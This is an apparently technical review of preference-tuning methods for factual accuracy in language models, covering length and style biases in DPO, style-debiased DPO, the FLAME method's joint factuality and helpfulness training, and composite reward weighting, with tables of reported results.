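The pair in the worked example would fail the length condition because the short answer has half as many claims and presumably about half as many words. Two 200-word answers with 18 and 15 supported claims out of 20 would pass. The better answer in such a pair makes different claims instead of fewer, which is what factuality tuning is supposed to teach.

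With the filter in place, tuning did not reduce detail overall. Answers averaged 25.7 supported claims after DPO, compared with 23.5 for the original model and 17.5 after the SFT stage in between. But a judge preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's on only 37.8% of prompts, so the answers had become worse in some way that the claim count does not measure.

An answer may gain precision by being vague. "Lovelace published her notes in 1843" could be wrong, but "Lovelace made an important contribution to computing" hardly could be. If two answers are the same length, the vaguer one tends to have higher precision. The filter doesn't remove irrelevant answers either. The reply about immigration law to the question about Leon Wildes could be as long as a good biography. Chen and colleagues also found that general, loosely related statements had inflated precision in a reinforcement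 learning run without a reward for relevance.

Preferred and rejected answers can also differ in style, even when their lengths are similar. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines a dataset in which the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. A simple classifier could still easily tell preferred from rejected answers by their style. Balanced lengths therefore leave other shortcuts available, although this result does not prove that the style difference harmed the tuned model.

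*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) shows how much style can matter. It tested four DPO-tuned models on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The models gave the better answer the higher probability about 90% of the time when it also had the better style, but only 13–19% of the time, far below chance, when it had the worse style. These models were trained on general preferences, and some of their reliance on style may predate DPO. Still, training on factuality pairs that differ consistently in style would risk teaching a similar reliance.

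Even the length problem does not disappear entirely. A tolerance of 10% allows a set of pairs in which the preferred answer is always 8% shorter. Park and colleagues' average gaps were no larger than that, although many of their individual pairs differed by much more. Nor is it enough for the average gap to be zero, because length can still be correlated with truth. Suppose that the rejected answers all have 150 words and that the pairs come in two equally common kinds:

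| | Extra true claims in the preferred answer | Extra words in the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the pairs | 3 | −10 |
| Second half of the pairs | 1 | +10 |

All of these pairs meet the length condition, and their average length difference is zero. In Moya and colleagues' approximation, DPO pushes every pair toward the same score gap. If a true claim adds $c$ to the score and ten words add $s$, then $3c - s$ must equal $c + s$, so $s = c$ and ten extra words raise the score as much as one extra true claim.

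Correcting for length can also create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with online reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open factual questions right. Neither of these two changes occurred without the penalty. Similarly, when Ferrara and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, and more of them contained Markdown formatting than after plain DPO. A filter is milder than a penalty, but it doesn't remove the other differences between the answers either.

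### Reversing the direction of the shift

Answers become shorter or longer depending on which ones the researchers mark as preferred. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) show this by labeling the same texts in two ways. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. In each pair, the preferred answer was a correct one prepared in advance, and the rejected answer was the model's own. On multiple-choice questions, the prepared answers averaged 61 words and the model's averaged 135.

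About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so most pairs did little to make the model more accurate and largely trained it to write shorter answers. Plain DPO cut the model's average output from 28 words to 15.

Style-debiased DPO begins by asking a judge model whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. If it is, the pair stays as it was. If it is correct, the two answers swap places, so the model's own, usually longer answer becomes the preferred one. The swapped pairs receive the weight

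$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer was wrong. With $p = 0.33$, the weight is about 0.49. Out of 100 pairs, 33 then push toward the style of the prepared answers, and 67 push away from it with a combined weight of 67 × 0.49 = 33.

This is a variation on an idea from Moya and colleagues, who add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style and label them at random. (Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) later found in *Selective Tie Learning* that a well-chosen subset of such pairs works about as well as a larger random one.) Yamamoto and Kawahara instead find these pairs in their existing data and choose the labels so that the style effects cancel.

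The cancellation holds only on average and only at the first step. The average output length rose from about 28 words to 200 at the most accurate point in training and 382 at the end. The median rose from 11 to 140 and then 150, so a few very long answers do not explain the shift. Swapping the labels on two thirds of the pairs had made the method lengthen answers instead of shortening them.

Training settings also affect length. Doubling the learning rate raised plain DPO's average output to 223 words, but more than a third of its answers no longer followed the required format, so the model had probably broken down rather than learned to prefer longer answers. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, produced longer answers than plain DPO in Ferrara and colleagues' test but two-word answers in Yamamoto and Kawahara's.

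Style-debiased DPO improved accuracy on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The model chose the right option 56.2% of the time before preference tuning, at best 56.0% after plain DPO, and at best 59.2% after the debiased version at the same learning rate. The extra words in its answers were mostly reasoning before the chosen letter. The other test required short answers about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given period. Neither test measured factual precision in long answers.

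Some of the extra words were repetition rather than added detail. On the questions about changing facts, 18% of the debiased model's answers were longer than 1,000 words. In 300 of these long answers, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two others.

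## Training on factuality pairs and instruction-following pairs together

FLAME, the method that Lin and colleagues built after their biography pilot, trains one model on factuality pairs and instruction-following pairs together. It starts from the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, and covers everyday requests ranging from a history of coffee to a bedtime story. FLAME changes both the SFT stage and the DPO stage. Lin and colleagues also trained models with only one of these changes, and models with only one kind of pair, so readers can see most of what each change and each kind of pair does.

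### The procedure that FLAME modifies

The method builds on a procedure in which a model grades its own answers. The pretrained model first goes through SFT on 3,200 requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Each request is paired with the answer that people ranked best. The SFT data also contains 1,630 grading examples, each with a request, an answer, a short written assessment and a score from 1 to 5. The resulting model, called plain SFT below, can both answer requests and grade answers.

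The judge awards up to five points. An answer earns one for being relevant, one for covering a substantial part of the question, one for dealing usefully with its basic elements, one for being direct, comprehensive and well organized, and one for expert quality. Two of the five points reward coverage, and none requires the judge to check whether claims are true, so it will probably give a high score to a long answer full of confident errors.

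For the DPO stage, Llama-2-70B-Chat writes 20,000 new requests. The plain SFT model writes four answers to each and grades every answer three times, and the average grade is the instruction-following score. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, unless they tie. This produced 18,454 instruction-following pairs. DPO on these pairs alone is the ordinary way to make the model more helpful, and most of the win rates below are measured against the resulting helpfulness-only model.

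### What FLAME changes

FLAME treats fact-seeking requests differently from others. To identify them, it prompts the plain SFT model to judge whether the answer needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. For example, "Please give me a brief history of coffee" is fact-seeking, while "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" is not. The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 Open Assistant requests as fact-seeking.

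In the SFT stage, FLAME replaces the human answer to each of those 1,013 requests with ten answers from the pretrained model, which is given five similar requests and their human answers as examples in the prompt. It keeps the human answers to the other 2,187 requests. FLAME replaces the answers because, in the pilot, training on facts that the model did not already know seemed to teach it to make things up. An excellent answer from a volunteer who knows a lot about the Commodore 64 may therefore be bad training data if it contains facts the model doesn't know.

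In the DPO stage, the four sampled answers go to two separate scorers. One is the judge with the five-point rubric. The other, which sees only answers to fact-seeking requests, computes factual precision in much the same way as FActScore, with two 7-billion-parameter models and ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. (The search uses the request as its query, not the claim. A true claim about a side issue can therefore fail because none of the ten passages mentions it.)

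Suppose the four answers to the coffee question receive these invented scores:

| Answer | Instruction-following score | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 55% |
| B | 4.00 | 85% |
| C | 3.33 | 70% |
| D | 2.67 | 65% |

In the instruction-following pair, A is preferred to D. The factuality pair consists of the most accurate answer, B, and the least accurate, A, with B preferred. A is preferred in one pair and rejected in the other, but the pairs are compatible because a model can rank B above A and A above D.

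FLAME keeps a factuality pair only if the two instruction-following scores differ by at most 0.5. Here they differ by 0.33, so FLAME keeps the pair. If B had scored 3.67, the difference would be 0.66 and FLAME would discard the pair. Each score is an average of three grades, which are normally whole numbers, so scores move in steps of one third. In practice, the rule therefore keeps only pairs whose scores are equal or differ by one third. It ignores which answer scored higher, so it also discards pairs in which the more accurate answer is much more helpful.

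With this rule, the factuality pairs train the model for accuracy at a roughly constant level of helpfulness, much as the length filter of Chen and colleagues does at a roughly constant length. The rule left 3,315 factuality pairs, whereas a variant that ranked answers by a combined score and skipped the rule yielded 6,340, so the rule probably removed about half.

Lin and colleagues compared all four answers with one another to get more pairs, keeping every pair with a precision gap of at least 0.2. This raised the number of pairs to 5,126, but biography precision barely changed (from 44.9% to 45.0%) and the win rate fell slightly (from 51.7% to 50.7%), so more pairs from the same four answers evidently add little.

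### How good the factuality scorer is

The factuality scorer is fairly noisy. Lin and colleagues tested it on answers in which people had marked the errors, comparing the ranking by the scorer's error counts with the ranking by the human counts. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.34. If there are no ties, the scorer puts two randomly chosen answers in the same order as people do about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered the correlation to 0.25.

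Picking the best and worst of four answers should be more reliable than ranking two chosen at random, because the gaps are larger. Even so, a fair number of the 3,315 pairs must rank the worse answer first, and the factuality pairs produced gains despite these errors.

Exempting non-factual sentences from the factuality score made the tuned model less accurate. The scorer normally checks every sentence, even one like "Of course", which no Wikipedia passage could support. Lin and colleagues prompted the SFT model to exempt sentences that contain no factual knowledge, but it also exempted factual claims such as "It was succeeded by the Commodore 128". With this filter, the tuned model's biographies contained an average of 36.8 unsupported claims instead of 30.3, and precision fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, about the same as without any factuality pairs.

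### How often training uses each pair

DPO then runs on the two sets together for 500 steps of 64 pairs each, or 32,000 draws. Lin and colleagues write that they "uniformly sample between" the two sets, which can mean two things. If each draw first picks a set with equal probability, half of the draws are factuality pairs. Each factuality pair then comes up about 4.8 times on average, and each instruction-following pair about 0.9 times. If the draws are instead uniform over the pool of 21,769 pairs, every pair comes up about 1.5 times on average, and only 15% of the draws are factuality pairs. The first reading seems more natural to me as English, but anyone reproducing the method would have to ask Lin and colleagues.

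 The difference matters when the two scorers disagree.

### When the two rankings contradict each other

Suppose the judge prefers answer A to answer B, while the factuality scorer prefers B to A, and both pairs are in the training set. Let $m$ be the bracket from the DPO loss, here the change in A's log-probability since training began minus the change in B's. The instruction-following pair contributes $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The factuality pair has the answers the other way round, so it contributes $-\log\sigma(-\beta m)$. If training gives them the weights $w_h$ and $w_f$, their joint loss is

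$$L(m) = -w_h\log\sigma(\beta m) - w_f\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = \beta\big[w_f\,\sigma(\beta m) - w_h\,\sigma(-\beta m)\big]$$

At the start of training $m = 0$, and both sigmoids equal one half. With equal weights the slope is then zero, so the two pairs cancel and the model learns nothing from either. With unequal weights, the loss is lowest where the two terms in the bracket are equal. Since $\sigma(\beta m)/\sigma(-\beta m) = e^{\beta m}$, that happens at

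$$\beta m^* = \ln\frac{w_h}{w_f}$$

With weights of 3 to 1 in favor of helpfulness, the optimal margin $\beta m^*$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in FLAME, $m^*$ is about 11. The sigmoid of $\ln 3$ is 0.75, which is the helpfulness pair's share of the total weight. DPO therefore balances the two pairs in proportion to their weights instead of fitting only the heavier one. A pair with no opposing pair has no finite optimal margin, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

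The losses on two contradictory pairs are both positive at every margin $m$, so only their slopes can cancel, and with equal weights this happens only at $m = 0$. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) is therefore a little loose in describing opposite loss terms as canceling each other out, as are Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) when they write in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that one loss is the negative of the other. If other training pairs push $m$ away from zero, the contradictory pairs pull it back toward the two answers' original relative probability.

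In FLAME, the weights depend on how pairs are sampled. If every pair in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, two pairs that contradict each other have equal weight, and the model learns no preference between the two answers. If half the draws come from each set, a factuality pair counts 5.6 times as much as an instruction-following pair, and the optimum is a margin of $\ln 5.6$, or 1.7, in favor of the accurate answer.

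Direct contradictions should be uncommon in FLAME, though, because of the 0.5 rule. An instruction-following pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the four answers. The factuality pair can contain the same two answers and survive the rule only if all four scores are within half a point of one another. Any contradiction would therefore reverse only a small difference in the judge's scores. Lin and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were.

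Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had conflicting labels. Performance on both goals fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90%, a method that trains a separate model for each goal and averages their parameters ended up close to the untuned SFT model. The damage was smaller for correctness and verbosity, a combination that resembles factuality and detail, than for helpfulness and harmlessness. This evidence is indirect because none of their main methods pools the pairs as FLAME does.

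In the same experiments, models trained on fewer conflicting pairs covered a narrower range of trade-offs between the goals. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) compared a method that selects pairs freely with a version that replaces conflicting pairs with agreeing ones, and its results suggest that some conflicting pairs are worth keeping for training. Another option is to resolve each conflict in advance, as *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does by swapping the labels whenever the preferred answer contains errors and the rejected one doesn't.

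Two pairs can also conflict without sharing any answers, such as when one favors a longer answer and the other a shorter one. The 0.5 rule does not address this kind of conflict, which is probably the more important kind in FLAME.

### Three kinds of DPO from one SFT model

Lin and colleagues ran DPO on the plain SFT model three times: with instruction-following pairs only, with factuality pairs only, and with both. All win rates are against the helpfulness-only model on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Lengths are averages, almost certainly in characters, although Lin and colleagues do not state the unit.

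| All AlpacaEval prompts | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 27.1% | 897 |
| Helpfulness-only DPO | 50.0% | 1,470 |
| Factuality-only DPO | 40.8% | 1,160 |
| Joint DPO | 51.7% | 1,474 |

The factuality tests use biographies of the 183 people from the pilot, the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that the SFT model classified as fact-seeking, and FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from several sources.

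| | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | | |
| Plain SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 1,221 |
| Helpfulness-only DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 1,494 |
| Factuality-only DPO | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 1,166 |
| Joint DPO | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 1,395 |
| **Fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts** | | | | |
| Plain SFT | 38.6% | 16.7 | 29.0 | 969 |
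| Helpfulness-only DPO | 41.6% | 22.9 | 34.6 | 1,586 |
| Factuality-only DPO | 48.2% | 17.5 | 19.0 | 1,192 |
| Joint DPO | 45.0% | 23.1 | 28.7 | 1,528 |
| **FAVA** | | | | |
| Plain SFT | 54.4% | 21.2 | 25.8 | 912 |
| Helpfulness-only DPO | 52.9% | 28.1 | 26.8 | 1,540 |
| Factuality-only DPO | 57.9% | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1,104 |
| Joint DPO | 56.4% | 27.1 | 23.3 | 1,422 |

Helpfulness-only DPO lengthened biographies by 22% and answers on the other tests by more than 60%. It added supported claims on every test, but it also added unsupported ones, and on biographies it added more than twice as many errors as correct facts. Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta tuned on its own much larger collection of human preferences, is a more extreme case. It beat the helpfulness-only model on 66.2% of the prompts, but its biographies had a precision of 33.2% and averaged 43.6 unsupported claims each.

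### Factuality-only tuning did not make the model less helpful

Lin and colleagues say that tuning on factuality alone degrades the ability to follow instructions. Compared with helpfulness-only DPO, the model did do worse, with a win rate of 40.8%. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 points, so the loss is far too large to be chance. But the plain SFT model, from which the training started, won only 27.1% against the same opponent. Factuality-only DPO raised the win rate by almost 14 points. The model became more helpful, just not as much as it would have with pairs chosen for helpfulness. (Lin and colleagues did not let the judge compare the factuality-only model with plain SFT directly, but a gap of this size against a common opponent leaves little doubt about who would win.)

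Ranking by accuracy can make answers shorter, but the factuality-only model's answers shrank only on biographies, by 5%. On the other three test sets, they became 21% to 29% longer.

On FAVA, the factuality-only model wrote longer answers than plain SFT (1,104 characters versus 912) but made fewer claims (36 versus 47). That is one claim for every 31 characters, compared with one for every 19 under plain SFT. On the fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts, the model made one claim for every 33 characters, compared with 21 under plain SFT, while on biographies the ratio hardly changed. Some of the additional text per claim could be useful explanation, and some could be the vagueness that precision rewards. The published results don't distinguish the two.

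Part of the explanation may be that some of the plain SFT answers were poor. When asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, the plain SFT model produced a bare list of names. Every actor from number 24 onward is called John, and the list eventually repeats the same four Johns until it reaches the length limit. Such a list packs many claims into few characters. Almost any training that favors the better of the model's own answers should make lists like this rarer, even if the answers are ranked only on truth.

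### What the instruction-following pairs restored

Joint DPO had a win rate of 51.7%, within one standard error of 50%, so the joint model was about as helpful as the helpfulness-only model and much more helpful than the factuality-only one. Its answers were almost exactly as long as the helpfulness-only model's on AlpacaEval overall, and 4% to 8% shorter on the three factuality tests. Win rates were consistently higher when answers were longer, which may account for part of the gain.

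Joint training also restored detail. Compared with factuality-only DPO, the joint model made 3.9 more supported claims per biography, 5.6 more on the fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts and 7.1 more on FAVA. These gains equal 80% to 100% of the difference between the factuality-only and helpfulness-only models. Precision fell by 2.2, 3.2 and 1.5 points respectively, because the additional claims were less reliable than the rest. The joint model still kept at least half of factuality-only tuning's precision advantage over helpfulness-only tuning.

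The number of errors added per additional correct fact is one measure of what the factuality pairs contributed. The table uses the factuality-only model as the baseline.

| Unsupported claims added per supported claim added | Joint DPO | Helpfulness-only DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| FAVA | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Both models added errors along with the extra detail, but joint DPO added fewer errors for the detail it gained on every test. A reader who will check each claim anyway may want the longer answer, but one who won't is probably better off without the 10 to 15 claims that joint DPO adds. Fewer than half of those claims are right on two of the three tests, and about half are right on the third.

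Compared with plain SFT, the joint model improves only modestly on biographies. Its biographies are longer, but precision barely changed, from 44.7% to 44.9%. On the other two tests, joint training raised both precision and detail. Few, if any, of the training examples are biographies, and many of the 183 people are obscure, so the model has few true facts to add.

### The changed SFT stage

The runs so far all use FLAME's DPO stage without its SFT stage. The changed SFT stage alone raised biography precision from 44.7% to 49.5%, mostly by cutting unsupported claims from 26.8 to 19.5. The judge preferred its answers to plain SFT's on 51.2% of the prompts. Replacing all the human answers, not just those to fact-seeking requests, gave a similar precision (48.5%) but a win rate of 48.1%. This fits the idea that human answers teach a model how to respond well and, for stories and advice, don't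 harm its accuracy, although both win rates are close to 50%.

Combining the two stages gives the full method. The table compares it with the runs that change only one stage or neither.

| | Plain SFT, helpfulness-only DPO | Plain SFT, joint DPO | Changed SFT, helpfulness-only DPO | Changed SFT, joint DPO (full FLAME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50.0% | 51.7% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| **Biographies** | | | | |
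| Factual precision | 42.3% | 44.9% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| Supported claims | 24.6 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| Unsupported claims | 35.0 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| **Fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts** | | | | |
| Factual precision | 41.6% | 45.0% | 43.9% | 48.7% |
| Supported claims | 22.9 | 23.1 | 21.6 | 24.1 |
| Unsupported claims | 34.6 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| **FAVA** | | | | |
| Factual precision | 52.9% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 58.9% |
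| Supported claims | 28.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 29.0 |
| Unsupported claims | 26.8 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 22.2 |

In the study's best result, full FLAME made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than ordinary helpfulness-only training on all three tests, at about the same win rate. On biographies, most of the improvement came from the SFT stage. Changing only that stage added 4.0 points of precision, and changing only the DPO stage added 2.6. On the other two tests, the DPO stage contributed more, adding 3.4 and 3.5 points, compared with 2.3 and 2.1 from the SFT stage.

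Full FLAME also has slightly higher precision than factuality-only DPO from plain SFT, with far more detail. The two models differ in their SFT stage as well as their pairs, so this comparison doesn't show that joint tuning preserves precision. Lin and colleagues never ran factuality-only DPO after the changed SFT stage. From plain SFT, adding the instruction-following pairs lowered precision on biographies by 2.2 points. If the drop were the same after the changed stage, factuality-only DPO would reach about 50% there, and joint tuning would again be less accurate. That is only a guess, but the existing runs give no reason to expect the drop to disappear.

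Even the comparison between the two SFT stages changes both the starting point and the preference pairs, because the SFT model also writes the four answers and acts as the judge. Changing the SFT stage increased the number of factuality pairs from 3,315 to 4,211.

DPO on both kinds of pairs still lowered precision on biographies, from 49.5% for the changed SFT model to 47.9%. The pretrained model, with a few example biographies in its prompt and no tuning, reached 53.1%, higher than any tuned model, though with only 15.3 supported claims. Lin and colleagues suspect that tuning a model to follow instructions generally reduces its factual accuracy, and leave the question to future work.

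The gains did not extend to tests with short answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, full FLAME scored 69.1% and helpfulness-only training from plain SFT scored 69.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 58.2% and 59.3% respectively. Both scored 30.5% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

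### Leaving out the prompt filter

FLAME creates factuality pairs only for fact-seeking requests. Lin and colleagues tested this choice by creating them for every request, starting from plain SFT. Biography precision rose from 44.9% to 46.8%, but supported claims fell from 23.7 to 21.7, and the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%. A story about a pig on the moon contains hardly any claims that Wikipedia supports, so ranking such stories by precision is random at best and may favor dull ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that identifying the fact-seeking requests is essential. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because dropping the filter presumably also increased the number of factuality pairs. If training drew evenly from the whole pool, factuality pairs made up a larger share of the training data, which alone would move the results toward those of factuality-only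 DPO.

### A rare person and a famous one

Lin and colleagues also show answers from three of the models: plain SFT, helpfulness-only DPO and full FLAME. They conclude that FLAME gives detailed answers to most requests, but makes fewer errors on obscure subjects by saying less about them. In their conference slides, they make the stronger claim that FLAME adjusts the length of its answers to the difficulty of the question.

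The obscure subject is Marianne McAndrew, who played Irene Molloy in the film *Hello, Dolly!* The helpfulness-only model wrote a numbered list of about 200 words that includes two named husbands, the years of a marriage and a divorce, and a part in *The Great Gatsby*. Full FLAME wrote about 180 words. Instead of naming the husbands, its answer says only that she "was married twice and had two children", which is harder to get wrong. But it also gives an exact birth date, a list of early film roles and a later career as a real estate agent in California. The film came out in 1969, but the three models give 1964, 1968 and 1964.

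The famous subject is the South Korean actor Ji Sung. All three answers are detailed and mostly correct. The plain SFT answer is about 230 words long, the helpfulness-only model's about 215, and FLAME's about 195. Plain SFT gives his birthday as February 27, 1977, while both DPO models give February 29, which is impossible because 1977 was not a leap year.

FLAME's answers are about 10% shorter than the helpfulness-only model's for both the obscure actress and the famous actor. These two examples don't support the claim about difficulty, though they are too few to refute it. A better test would group the 183 people by how well known they are and compare answer length and claim counts across the groups. Lin and colleagues did not report this comparison.

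On the Broadway question, FLAME replaces false claims with true ones instead of leaving them out, so its answer is as detailed as the helpfulness-only model's. That model lists a number of Tony Awards after nearly every name, including three for Meryl Streep, who has never won one, and two for Denzel Washington, who has won one. FLAME correctly credits Streep with three Academy Awards and Washington with two, but it dates Robert De Niro's Broadway debut to 1965, some twenty years too early.

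## Merging the two goals into one ranking

FLAME's joint training makes two kinds of pairs from the same four answers. A simpler design scores each answer on factuality and instruction-following, adds the weighted scores, and pairs the highest total with the lowest. The weights then determine how most conflicts between the two goals are resolved before training begins.

### How the weight decides the winner

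Lin and colleagues tried this design as a variant of FLAME. If $h$ is the instruction-following score (1 to 5) and $f$ is factual precision (0 to 1), each answer gets the composite score

$$h + 5f$$

Here are the four invented answers about the history of coffee again, with the weight of 5 and two others for comparison:

| Answer | $h$ | $f$ | $h + f$ | $h + 5f$ | $h + 20f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
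| A | 4.33 | 0.55 | 4.88 | 7.08 | 15.33 |
| B | 4.00 | 0.85 | 4.85 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| C | 3.33 | 0.70 | 4.03 | 6.83 | 17.33 |
| D | 2.67 | 0.65 | 3.32 | 5.92 | 15.67 |
| **Resulting pair** | | | A over D | B over D | B over A |

A weight of 1 gives the same pair as FLAME's instruction-following pair, and a weight of 20 gives the same pair as the factuality one. A weight of 5 gives a new pair, B over D, in which B is better at both instruction following and factuality. Answer A, whose two scores conflicted, is no longer in the pair. Any weight between about 1.1 and 16.6 would give this new pair, so the exact choice hardly matters here.

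For other answers, the weight changes which one ranks higher. At a weight of 5, one point of helpfulness counts as much as 20 percentage points of precision. An answer with a helpfulness score of 5 and a precision of 40% totals 7.0, which beats an answer with a helpfulness score of 3 and a precision of 75% (6.75). DPO would then train the model toward the less accurate answer. At a weight of 6, the more accurate answer ranks higher, with 7.5 against 7.4.

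Multiplying precision by 5 gives the two scores similar ranges, but each score's influence on the ranking depends on how much it varies among answers to the same request. If the four precisions lie between 60% and 66%, they can change the total by only 0.3, so a helpfulness score that runs from 2 to 4 will almost entirely determine the ranking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) documents the opposite imbalance in a reward for online reinforcement learning, where the factuality term outweighed the relevance term so heavily that true but off-topic claims raised the reward.

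Some developers don't set an explicit weight for each goal. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that gave most answers a single helpfulness score from 1 to 10, based on six criteria that included correctness, depth and creativity. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, if the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. With this kind of score, the judge implicitly determines how much correctness counts, and the weight may differ between prompts.

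### FLAME's composite pairs

Lin and colleagues compared the composite pairs with their usual factuality pairs, starting both runs from plain SFT. The win rates are against the helpfulness-only model, whose biographies had a precision of 42.3%.

| | Number of pairs | Win rate | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factuality pairs | 3,315 | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| Composite pairs | 6,340 | 50.1% | 45.1% |

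The composite pairs also raised precision by almost three points over helpfulness-only training, at about the same win rate. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a single reward can improve both factuality and helpfulness. That would be convenient for online reinforcement learning, which usually needs one number per answer.

The comparison does not show which design is better. A difference of 1.6 points in win rate is small for a test with 805 prompts. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be up to 2.5 points, though it should be somewhat lower because both models answered the same prompts. The 0.2-point difference in precision is even weaker evidence. If precision has a standard deviation of 20 points across biographies, which is a guess, the average over 183 biographies has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

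Besides using different scoring, the composite run skipped the 0.5 rule on helpfulness scores and had almost twice as many pairs as the other run. If training drew evenly from the whole pool, composite pairs made up 26% of the draws, compared with 15% for the separate factuality pairs.

Neither run seems to have used a single ranking. Lin and colleagues present the composite score as another way to create the factuality pairs, so the 18,454 instruction-following pairs apparently stayed in the training set. Helpfulness therefore counted twice in the composite run, once in those pairs and once in the composite score. A proper test would train only on composite pairs, at several weights, and report the number of supported claims and the length of the answers. Lin and colleagues report neither for the composite run.

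### Adding checks to a human-preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, did train on a single combined ranking. Their starting point is ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers by human preference. They add the results of separate checks to its score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is ArmoRM's score, each $a_i$ is the result of one check, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that apply to request $x$. A language model reads the request and picks the checks. For example, a history of coffee in under 200 words needs a factuality check and a length check, while a 14-line poem needs only a length check. All the weights are 1.0.

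The factuality check compares two answers instead of verifying every claim. A language model looks for their main contradiction, writes a search query about it, gathers evidence, and scores both answers. If one answer says coffee reached Europe in the 16th century and the other says the 18th, the model looks for evidence about that date. This saves many searches, but it can miss an error that both answers share or a false claim on a point that only one answer mentions. The evidence can come from Google or from the checking model's own memory, and using memory worked slightly better overall in tests of the reward system.

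For the other check, a language model lists the explicit requirements in the request, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and writes a short Python program to test each one. The score is the share of requirements that the answer meets. Peng and colleagues call this score instruction following, but it is much narrower than FLAME's score of the same name. In their system, ArmoRM's score covers everything else that makes an answer helpful.

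(Equal weights may not mean equal influence here either. The main text describes factuality scores between 0 and 1, but the prompt asks the model for scores from 1 to 10. Presumably Peng and colleagues rescale them, since otherwise the factuality check could easily swamp the other.)

Peng and colleagues replaced each check with a language model that scores the answer directly, to see what the check contributes. The numbers are the share of test pairs in which the system, running on GPT-4o mini, picked the better answer.

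| | RM-Bench (general chat, including factual errors) | IFBench (explicit requirements) |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Factuality check replaced | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| Requirements check replaced | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| Relevant check chosen by hand | 76.7% | 77.5% |

Each check mainly catches its own kind of error. Choosing the check by hand also worked better than letting the model choose, so a combined score can become less accurate when it includes the wrong checks.

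For DPO, Peng and colleagues used a version of the system that runs on small open models. They started from an SFT version of Zephyr-7B, sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 requests, and, for each request, paired the answers with the highest and lowest total scores. They also built pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several other models had already answered each request.

On factuality, the combined score did better than ArmoRM alone in three of four comparisons:

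| Factuality tests | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.8 | 39.5 |
| UltraFeedback answers, ArmoRM | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| UltraFeedback answers, combined score | 55.1 | 44.1 |
| Own answers, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 |
| Own answers, combined score | 55.3 | 48.5 |

On TriviaQA, which tests short answers to trivia questions, training on ArmoRM's ranking of the model's own answers lowered the score by 3.2 points. Training on the combined ranking left it half a point above the starting model's. The checks therefore seem to have prevented a loss more than they improved accuracy. On TruthfulQA, training on ArmoRM's ranking alone raised the score, and adding the checks raised it further when the training answers were the model's own.

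The instruction-following tests measure compliance with explicit requirements:

| Instruction-following tests | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback answers, ArmoRM | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback answers, combined score | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Own answers, ArmoRM | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Own answers, combined score | 58.2 | 65.7 |

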